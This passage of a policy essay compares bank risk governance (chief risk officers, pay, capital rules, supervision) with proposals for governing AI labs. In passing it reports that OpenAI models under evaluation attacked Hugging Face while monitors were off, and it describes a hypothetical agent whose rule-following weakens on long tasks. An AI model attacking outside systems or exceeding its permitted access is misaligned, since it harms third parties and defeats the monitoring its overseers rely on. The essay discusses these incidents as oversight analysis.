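American law later provided a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Some banks already had both, and others had to create them. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed in the two groups, using 94 banks. If share prices became, for example, a third less volatile in both groups, the new CROs would be unlikely to be the reason.

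The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar except for the legal duty. They later extended the data to 2018 and summarised 120 versions of the two tests in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). The new committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 per cent of them, significantly higher risk in 14 per cent, and no significant effect in the other 83 per cent.

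Chance could easily produce the 3 per cent. The 14 per cent is higher than chance would suggest, but the tests reuse the same banks, so it is weak evidence that CROs did harm. The 2019 version also found that bank risk fell markedly after the law passed, so another part of the law, or the end of the crisis, probably made banks safer.

This is better evidence about cause than the earlier studies offer, but it concerns a narrower question. The researchers counted an executive as a CRO if the job title contained the word "risk", and could not tell whether that person had the power to stop anything. They also found too few banks near the $50 billion line to repeat the second test for CROs. The formal roles can guarantee little. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a CRO and a board risk committee when the London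 Whale's trades went wrong.

Whether a bank chose to have a risk committee seems to matter. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that banks became no safer after the law forced them to set one up. Banks that had chosen to have one had lower tail risk, though their share prices were more volatile from day to day. Banks whose voluntary committees had more risk expertise also had fewer bad assets and earned more for the risk they took. Again, the cause could be the banks' own caution rather than the committees.

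Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees for more than an hour each. The chairs said they actively questioned managers, but that tasks required by regulators took up much of their time. Few chairs would say that their own committee simply approves what managers propose, so their complaint about time is more convincing than their claim that they actively question managers.

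A lab that appoints a risk executive only because the European Code of Practice calls for one is in much the same position as the banks that Dodd-Frank forced to comply, and it shouldn't expect the appointment to make it safer. Giving that executive high rank and a direct line to the board looks more promising, although the evidence for both comes from studies that cannot establish causation.

### Departments without rank

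Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy regulators but leave real power with the traders. A risk manager in that position can give a correct warning without changing what the bank does. In 2007 a banker told American Banker that a chief executive could overrule or undercut the chief risk officer.

Rank also affects what a department is willing to say. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of fifteen large international banks in the year before the crisis, describes senior risk officers trying to be both police and advisers. Officers who only cite rules lose the traders' respect, but those who become valued advisers may find it harder to refuse them. In a lab, researchers would likewise invite a helpful risk manager to meetings early and tell an obstructive one as little as possible. A risk manager who has guaranteed access to test results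 and can take concerns to the board depends less on the researchers' goodwill.

### Departments that make others careless

A powerful CRO can also add to a bank's risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied why banks bought so many new and complex derivatives after regulators tried to restrain them. According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, they examined the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a CRO used more of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps, but no more of the traditional ones, such as futures.

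Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that risk managers had lost influence in the prosperous 1990s and regained it by promising to raise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit per unit of measured risk. A CRO with this aim will favour a profitable trade that adds little to VaR, even if its rare worst case would be ruinous. The second is that managers on the trading desks policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for monitoring risk.

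As with the others, it is hard to establish cause from this study, because a bank that meant to expand in derivatives had good reason to hire a CRO first. Holding more derivatives also doesn't necessarily put a bank in more danger, since banks use some of them as insurance. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk departments, and that stronger departments went with lower tail risk. Both sets of findings could be true, since a strong department may let a bank trade more while losing less on its worst days.

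Both mechanisms could easily appear in a lab. A risk department that wants influence may present itself as the team that gets models released faster, by finding just enough safeguards to justify each launch. Researchers may stop looking for dangers because a whole department does it for them. A lab can counter the first by judging the department on the accuracy of its warnings rather than the number of launches it helped with. The second is harder to prevent, but keeping each research manager answerable for the risks of their own model should help.

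### Lehman Brothers went round its risk department

Lehman had a CRO (Madelyn Antoncic), a firm-wide risk limit, and regular reports on how much of that limit it was using. According to a 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, managers raised the limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. For several months in 2007 they also did not count some of Lehman's largest risks against the limit, including a $2.3 billion stake in the purchase of Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings. If Lehman had counted that stake promptly, the reports would have shown at once that the firm was over its limit. Lehman's stress tests also left out many of its property and private equity investments.

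In 2007 Lehman moved Antoncic to a job dealing with government regulators and gave the role of chief risk officer to its finance chief. Antoncic later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, that senior managers had been pushing too hard.

Valukas did not think these decisions gave grounds for suing the executives. Lehman set the limits itself, and its managers could change them. A bank can therefore bypass its risk department without breaking any rule, by raising a limit, leaving a position out or giving the risk officer another job.

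An AI lab could do the same by leaving a model out of its safety tests because only employees will use it, or by describing a large training run as an experiment. Not every gap of this kind is deliberate. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that anyone switched them off to avoid scrutiny. A lab can close both kinds of gap by having the risk department decide which models and runs count, and requiring anyone who wants to exclude one to ask. The board should decide on increases in the highest limits.

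### Paying people to object

The Financial Stability Forum's 2009 *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* recommends that banks pay risk staff "in a manner that is independent of the business areas they oversee" and in keeping with the importance of their role. Later that year the Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board, set different standards for risk-takers. Senior executives should wait years for a large part of their bonus and receive more than half of the bonus in shares or something similar, so that they lose money if their decisions turn out badly.

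A bank can follow the rule for risk staff fairly easily. Someone who oversees bond trading can own shares in the bank, because bond trading is only one of the things that determine the share price. In an AI lab, one new model may account for much of the company's value, so the people who judge whether it is safe may oversee nearly the whole business. If the lab pays them in shares, their pay depends on the product they are supposed to be willing to stop.

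In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl argued that AI companies should pay cash to the staff who decide whether a model is safe to release. Scholl observed that nearly all staff at these companies, including those evaluators, receive much of their pay in equity. The equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the people who should raise the alarm could lose a great deal of money by doing so.

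One objection is that owning shares should make an evaluator more careful, because a catastrophe would ruin the company too. Some evidence from banks supports this. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015) describes a talk in which Dobbin reported that chief executives who owned a lot of their bank's shares restrained the CRO's use of risky derivatives.

Whether it works for an evaluator depends on the numbers. Let *d* be the share of the company's value that a halt would destroy, *h* the share that a catastrophe would destroy, and *p* the chance of a catastrophe if the release goes ahead. If a halt would prevent the catastrophe, the evaluator's shares reward objecting only when:

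p × h > d, or p > d ÷ h

| Fall in value after a halt | Fall in value after a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe above which shares reward objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |

An evaluator with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a halt cut the company's value by 5 per cent. Even if a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, the evaluator would be better off financially staying silent until the chance of one passed 5 per cent. A board that tolerates a chance of 1 in 1,000 wants to hear an objection at a fiftieth of that 5 per cent. The third and fourth rows are worse because the lab bears only part of the harm. Most evaluators also care about the victims and their own reputation, so the shares are not the only influence. Paying them in cash would remove that influence, but they would still want to keep their jobs.

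The main practical argument against Scholl's proposal is that labs might lose scarce experts. A lab can afford to replace the current value of the shares with cash. Paying 40 evaluators an extra $1 million a year each would cost $40 million, less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's reported revenue for a single quarter. But the lab can't easily match the hope that the shares will be worth ten times as much in a few years. People who understand the newest models best often joined early and have already seen this happen once. Some would refuse a job without shares, or go to a competitor.

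A lab could pay risk staff partly in shares of a fund that holds the whole stock market. Like the lab's own shares, these can grow in value, but they depend little on any one release. The lab could also buy back the shares an evaluator already owns when they join the risk department. Temporary transfers from research would work less well, because someone who expects to return next year to a job that comes with shares has much the same conflict of interest as someone who owns them now.

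Paying evaluators much less in total would be a mistake. Two of the six items in Ellul and Yerramilli's index use the CRO's pay as a sign of influence. They also cite Keys and colleagues, who found that mortgages defaulted less often when the lender's risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. A lab could make its head of risk one of its best-paid executives without giving that person any shares.

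### When the shares start trading

Anthropic filed for a share sale in November 2026, and a stock-market listing changes this problem by making shares easier to sell. Before a listing, employees can usually sell only when the company arranges it, so an evaluator may be unable to remove the conflict even if they want to. After a listing, they can sell, typically once a waiting period of about six months ends. A listed lab could therefore require its evaluators to sell their shares and hold the proceeds in other assets.

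The pressure is probably greatest in the months before a listing, when a halt could lower the price at which the company raises money and reduce the wealth of nearly everyone the evaluator works with. Paying the evaluator in cash does not change colleagues' stake in the share price. A lab that plans to list should settle the rules for halting well before it sets a date, and avoid scheduling a major safety decision within a few weeks of the listing.

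Evaluators at a publicly traded lab would also hold inside information. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and the finding is likely to move the share price, they generally can't lawfully sell shares until investors learn of it. Selling on a schedule fixed in advance largely avoids this problem, and it also prevents evaluators from delaying a warning until after they sell.

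### The dismissals at OpenAI

Independence is also worth little if a manager can dismiss a risk officer for using it. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

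OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. In a public statement, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It has not published the details.

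The three dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason orally, not in writing, and that it was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which was part of the job. Wang says the company cited access to an executive's email, but that OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting and the IT department never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni shared material with other companies as part of work on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details first. They also deny leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to The Information, a news site.

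Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially secrets that could help someone steal a model, and it may have good legal reasons for not publishing the evidence. But an unjustified dismissal could look the same from outside. The three wrote that the way OpenAI carried out and explained the dismissals was discouraging others from speaking openly, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Staff could become reluctant to speak openly even if every accusation against the three were true, because they have not seen the evidence either.

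### Who may remove a risk officer

Many banking rules take the decision to remove a chief risk officer (CRO) away from the chief executive. European Union law, like the Basel Committee's guidance, requires the board to approve a CRO's removal. A Swiss circular on KPMG's website makes a bank's governing body responsible for appointing and removing both the CRO and the head of internal audit. James Lam, a veteran risk manager, wanted a similar written rule at E*Trade Bank. According to Banking Dive, it would have required the chief executive to get the risk committee's approval to hire or fire the CRO or change the CRO's pay.

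Such a rule should cover pay and transfers as well as dismissal. A chief executive who can't dismiss a CRO could still halve the CRO's bonus. Lehman replaced Antoncic as head of risk by transferring her, so a rule that covered only dismissal would not have applied.

None of the three people OpenAI dismissed was a CRO, so a bank's rule would not have covered them. Banks protect the CRO and rely on the CRO to protect the staff. This works if the staff report to a CRO who is independent of the business. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and OpenAI has not named a separate risk executive the three could have appealed to.

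A lab could extend some protection from dismissal to everyone who assesses its models or deals with outside auditors. If it suspected one of them of leaking secrets, it could suspend them and cut off their access within the hour. It would then wait perhaps ten working days before dismissing them, while someone outside the management chain, such as a director on the audit committee, reviewed the evidence and heard the employee's reply. If OpenAI had used such a process and had been in the right, the reviewer could have confirmed this without publishing anything confidential.

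A board that sides with the chief executive can still approve the removal of a CRO who has done nothing wrong. The Basel Committee therefore says the bank should also disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, who can request information that isn't public.

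## Capital requirements, law and outside supervision

A government can require a company to have a stronger risk department than its owners would choose to pay for. The case for this is better for AI labs than for banks, because a bank's risk department first protects the bank itself, whereas the worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on outsiders.

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and its next model could cause $5 trillion of damage. A bigger risk department would cost $2 billion and reduce the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $5 billion to society (0.1 per cent of $5 trillion) but at most $1 billion to the lab's owners, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. The owners would turn the department down, and purely as investors they would be right to do so. Regulators can make risk more expensive for the owners,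 or they can require the lab to have the bigger department.

### How capital rules make risk expensive

A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Unlike the liquidity reserve, it isn't cash that the bank keeps ready, and the bank can lend it out. The Basel rules compare capital with the bank's assets, after giving each asset a weight for its risk:

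capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The minimum for the best kind of capital, mostly shareholders' money, is 4.5 per cent. A buffer of 2.5 per cent brings the total to 7 per cent. A bank that uses part of the buffer can stay open but must restrict its dividends and bonuses. The weights below are typical.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $400 million | 0% | $0 |
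| Mortgages | $400 million | 35% | $140 million |
| Loans to companies | $200 million | 100% | $200 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $340 million |

With $30 million of capital, this bank has a ratio of 8.8 per cent. If it sells $100 million of government bonds and lends the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to $440 million and its ratio falls to 6.8 per cent. The bank is no bigger, but it has to raise another $800,000 of capital or cut back its lending. Staff who want to make riskier loans therefore have to compete for capital, so the risk department doesn't always have to persuade them to take less risk.

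### A reserve that grows with token revenue

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed a similar rule for labs in 2026. Chatwell thinks today's labs resemble trading desks before 2008, when competition pushed everyone to take more risk. Under the proposal, a lab would hold a reserve equal to a share of its token revenue, which is what customers pay for the tokens (words or parts of words) its models read and write. The proposal's percentages are illustrative.

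| Tier | How well people can check the model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specialised model | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% |
| 2. General model, audited | It has passed standard tests and thorough outside attacks; proofs cover some outputs | 5–10% |
| 3. Highly capable "black box" | Nobody can verify its reasoning, and it can act by itself | 20–35% or more |

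A lab that earned $20 billion a year from a tier 3 model would hold $5 billion in reserve, at a rate of 25 per cent. If the lab could move the model into tier 2, where the rate is 8 per cent, it would hold $1.6 billion. Chatwell expects investors to put a lower value on labs whose models need large reserves, so labs would have a reason to make a model easier to check before selling it widely. Independent researchers would do the measuring. Chatwell prefers reserves to insurance, partly because insurers would need a market in which someone was willing to bet against misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend).

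Holding the reserve costs the lab only the extra return it could earn by investing the money in its own business. If that investment would return 15 per cent and the reserve earns 4 per cent in government bonds, each dollar in reserve costs 11 cents a year. The tier 3 reserve would cost $550 million a year and the tier 2 reserve $176 million. The lab should therefore be willing to spend up to $374 million a year to move from tier 3 to tier 2, which would pay for a great deal of outside testing. But $550 million is less than 3 per cent of the model's revenue, so the reserve would seldom stop a lab from releasing a profitable model.

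One commenter objected that people who worry about misalignment mainly fear extinction and lost livelihoods, which are not financial losses. The commenter also saw no clear reason to regulate AI companies like banks, since they don't lend to the rest of the economy. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harm matters more, but replied that the financial cost is tangible and is probably the only means policymakers have of putting pressure on labs. Chatwell thought fines alone would work less well, because labs would be reluctant to set money aside for them in advance.

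This is a fair defence of the reserve as an incentive, but the reserve would fail as compensation in the cases that matter most. After an engineered epidemic, $5 billion could pay for vaccines but could not bring back the dead. Governments also have other ways to put pressure on labs. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from all public use (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

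Token revenue is also a poor measure of danger. An unreleased model earns nothing, so it would need no reserve, yet the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested. And if a lab halved its price and sold twice as many tokens, its reserve would stay the same even though customers, including any criminals, would be using its model twice as much.

### Compute at risk

Mehta, whose list of links between labs appeared earlier, starts with the models that labs use internally. These are often more capable than anything on sale, and most regulation applies only when a company releases a product. Mehta's "safety buffers" consist of testing, audits and restrictions, where Chatwell's consist of money. They depend on three measurements, of which the main one is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

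ECAR = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the number of operations used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. Reach also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many users and other systems the model could affect, compared with the most widely used model.

Mehta works through the example of an imaginary research agent, Model X, which about 400 of a lab's researchers use. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has many tools and persistent memory but can't release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, fairly high for an internal model, because it can write to a system that feeds the lab's products.

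ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵

The lab has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so the true autonomy could be as high as 0.85. The reach could be as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper figures:

ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

In the example, the strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Model X is in it because of the uncertainty, which gives the lab a reason to disclose more. Settling the autonomy figure at 0.70 would still leave ECAR at 5.25 × 10²⁵, so the lab would also have to narrow down the reach to leave the tier.

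The next measurement is how many hours people have spent red-teaming the model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Mehta gives less weight to testers who depend on the lab or have restricted access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team, with full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors who can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
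| A national AI safety institute that can only send it requests, at a raised limit | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The lab could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, or with 412 hours from the institute if it had full access. A lab therefore earns more credit per hour by giving independent evaluators full access, which labs have been slow to do.

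The last measurement is a robustness score, from 0 to 1, of how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, follows rules and uses its tools with restraint. Model X scores 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75, because its good behaviour weakens on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The lab must therefore block it from sending data out except to approved places, and stop it writing to the product system until independent auditors have reported. The lab may not give the model more users or tools, and independent evaluators must test it again before anyone reconsiders its tier.

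The same paper translates six parts of the Basel system.

| Part of the Basel system | What it does for banks | Mehta's version for labs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Riskier assets need more capital | Riskier models need more testing, audits and restrictions |
| Extra rules for the largest banks | Banks whose failure would hurt others face stricter requirements | "Systemically important" labs meet the strictest standards, and small projects do little paperwork |
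| Counter-cyclical buffers | Requirements rise when lending booms | Requirements rise when AI abilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure | Outsiders can judge a bank's risks | Labs publish their use of computing power, safety results and incidents |
| Living wills | A bank plans in advance for its own closure | A lab plans in advance how to shut down or retire a dangerous model |
| Expert staff at central banks | Supervisors can check banks' figures | Government specialists can check labs' claims |

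The third row has no existing counterpart in AI governance. A public index would track how fast the leading labs' ECAR was rising, their models' progress on standard tests, and any dangerous thresholds they had crossed. A regulator would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide how much to tighten the rules. Mehta argues that requirements that also relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government.

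### Gaming the numbers

Banks choose assumptions that make their assets look less risky when they calculate risk weights with their own models. Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights but $500 million under its own model. The Basel Committee's "output floor" requires the bank to use at least 72.5 per cent of the standard figure, or $725 million. At a capital ratio of 7 per cent, it then needs about $51 million of capital instead of $35 million.

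Labs would have the same reason to report a low ECAR. To counter this, Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach that any trained assessor would apply in the same way. A lab would publish both its own figure and the standard one, and outside auditors could check how it calculated them, with penalties for serious misreporting.

Another weakness, which honest reporting would not fix, is that the formula scores autonomy relative to other systems. If a rival built a far more autonomous system, Model X's autonomy score might fall from 0.70 to 0.50, and the best estimate of its ECAR would drop by more than a quarter without any change in the model. One lab's requirements would then loosen just when its competitors took more risk. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps pace with the industry, but a fixed baseline seems safer, like the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses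 as a comparison when assessing weapons risks.

Mehta concedes that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. An auditor can check that a bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, but has no such equation for checking what a model can do. AI abilities change within weeks or months, while credit booms take years, so supervisors would have less time to think. If a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can lend it money, but no equivalent rescue exists once a misaligned system has spread.

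Labs also lack a market in which lenders and trading partners constantly reprice their risk. Chatwell's proposal depends on such a market, and a stock-market listing would provide part of one. But the share price would reflect only what shareholders might lose. In the example of the $1 trillion lab, the other $4 trillion of damage would not affect the share price.

A regulator could therefore end up with ratios and tiers that look rigorous and give false assurance. Mehta takes this criticism seriously and proposes calibrating the numbers through exercises in which one team attacks and another responds. A competent risk officer could impose the restrictions in the example without calculating ECAR, knowing only that Model X could write to the product system and that outsiders had hardly tested the model. The formula would help more with comparing models across labs, which no single lab's risk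 officer can do.

### Laws that require a risk department

Neither proposal would require a lab to appoint a CRO, whereas US rules require large bank holding companies to have one. Those companies must also have a board risk committee that meets at least quarterly. An independent director must chair it, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm.

The Federal Reserve has strong powers to enforce such rules. Its examiners supervise the largest banks continuously and can see confidential records. In 2018, after staff at Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance and risk management, a limit that lasted until 2025. The equivalent for a lab would be a ban on larger training runs until its risk department was good enough, and no AI law now in force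 clearly provides for such a ban. Supervisors don't always use their powers, though, and they tolerated the vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

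The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't mention a risk department, and only Commitment 8 of the optional Code of Practice calls for something like one.

| | US rules for large banks | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
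| Risk committee and CRO | Required | Not required | Not in the Act; similar roles in the Code |
| Enforced by | Federal Reserve | State attorney general, through the courts | European Commission |
| Main penalties | Fines, orders and limits on growth | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |

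At the revenue it reportedly earned in the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI makes $1 million about every 20 minutes. Based on four such quarters, the maximum European fine would be around $800 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August. Mehta notes that the Act largely doesn't cover purely internal tools that a company never means to sell.

Bullock describes SB 53 as light-touch by design and mostly approves, but points out that a company can comply by publishing a document with very little in it. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework covers its practices in cursory terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's law gives some rule-making power to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Illinois has gone further and passed a law requiring outside audits. But the labs will choose and pay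 the auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete by being as little trouble as possible.

### Stock exchange rules

Stock exchange rules may also require a lab that lists its shares to set up part of a risk department. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, which must give managers and the board's audit committee continuing assessments of risk management and internal controls. The company can outsource this work to anyone except the firm that audits its accounts. A newly listed company has a year to comply.

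Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta trade, does not require listed companies to have internal auditors. It proposed such a rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Anthropic's choice of exchange could therefore determine whether it must have internal auditors after its planned listing, although large technology companies have usually employed them anyway.

The New York rule is useful but doesn't tell auditors which risks to examine. They could spend all their time on accounts, contracts and computer security without checking whether the lab's tests for biological weapons are sound. The board's audit committee would have to add that check to the audit.

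A stock market listing also changes who can defend the risk department. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Anthropic plans to give its founders shares with extra votes. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a growing part of the seven-person board, and eventually a majority. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, joined the trust in July. Critics complain that this arrangement leaves public shareholders little say. That may help a risk officer who wants to delay a profitable model, provided the founders and trustees are willing to use their votes to support the delay.

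### Proposals for supervising labs

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes that labs at first voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

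The plan focuses more on models than on how labs govern themselves. It would encourage labs to vet key staff and fund safety research properly, but it has no provision for a CRO. It would probably need a new law. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, according to Fortune (2026), and its expertise is in securities. The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order for such a body, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

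The White House settled for a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed in late September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal and external audits and board scrutiny among the accord's terms, which bring it close to the three lines model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding.

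A more detailed plan in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of the leading labs twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The June 2026 discussion draft would also turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, into something like a regulator with $100 million a year. CAISI would license the auditors and write rules about their conflicts of interest, which might prevent the race to the bottom that Bullock fears in Illinois.

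Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far but would not pass it as written. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and it is unclear how many laws that includes. The draft is also vague about what happens after a bad audit. CAISI could penalise a lab for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

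In July the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill includes risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

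*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contains the plan that most resembles bank supervision. A standing team of government examiners would inspect each lab's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve teams examine the largest banks, and other officials would test the models. ARI wants both because examiners could find that nobody ran the tests, and testers could find that a model had crossed a threshold without anyone acting on it.

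The examiners would check whether a lab followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private firms might later help with the first check, but only the government would do the second. Checking the framework's quality would address the weakness Bullock sees in SB 53, because a lab could no longer comply with a nearly empty document. Minimum standards could change but never allow more danger than before. Each lab would name an officer responsible for its framework, but this falls short of a CRO because ARI doesn't require the officer to be independent of research and products.

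ARI would apply the rules to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. Labs would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days. The plan is still an advocacy group's proposal. If enacted, it would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

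In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside labs with access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants speed limits, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The plan is an early outline and not yet a bill, though Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could do some of a second line's work and wouldn't depend on the lab's managers for promotion, but under a voluntary scheme the lab can ask them to leave.

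### Capture and cost

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is an obvious danger when those companies supply the money, the experts and the proposed rules. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned Amodei's earlier call to slow down, noting that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A rule that slows everyone equally does tend to preserve the leader's lead, which is a reason to be careful about who writes the rule but doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

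The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found a more specific sign of self-interest in a plan from OpenAI, which specifies how federal law would override state law much more fully than it specifies measurements, thresholds or assessors. If Congress passed such a plan quickly, the companies would get relief from state laws immediately, before the public got the safeguards.

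Experience in finance offers some support for letting an industry partly regulate itself. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight. A 2023 article in INSEAD Knowledge reached a similar view and identified hardly any successful self-regulation in technology, except perhaps in Japanese video games.

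Hassabis wants the industry's money because a testing body needs expensive specialists and computing power. The draft Act offers CAISI $100 million a year, which is about a day and a half of OpenAI's revenue. ARI suggests that labs pay private auditors through a fund run by the regulator, so that labs don't choose which auditors prosper. It would also cap the share of an auditor's income that could come from any one lab. Auditors and government examiners would rotate, and the rules would restrict job moves between them and the labs they had examined. A FINRA for AI could adopt the same safeguards.

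Outside supervision also takes time. If a major model comes out about every 110 days, a 30-day review takes up more than a quarter of the interval, although a lab can work on the next model meanwhile. Fixed costs weigh more on small companies, so heavy rules could protect the largest labs from competition. ARI and Mehta both try to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Some dangerous models may then escape the rules, since better methods let a company build a powerful model with less computing power. INSEAD Knowledge points out that Silicon Valley Bank was below the size at which the Federal Reserve's strictest scrutiny began.

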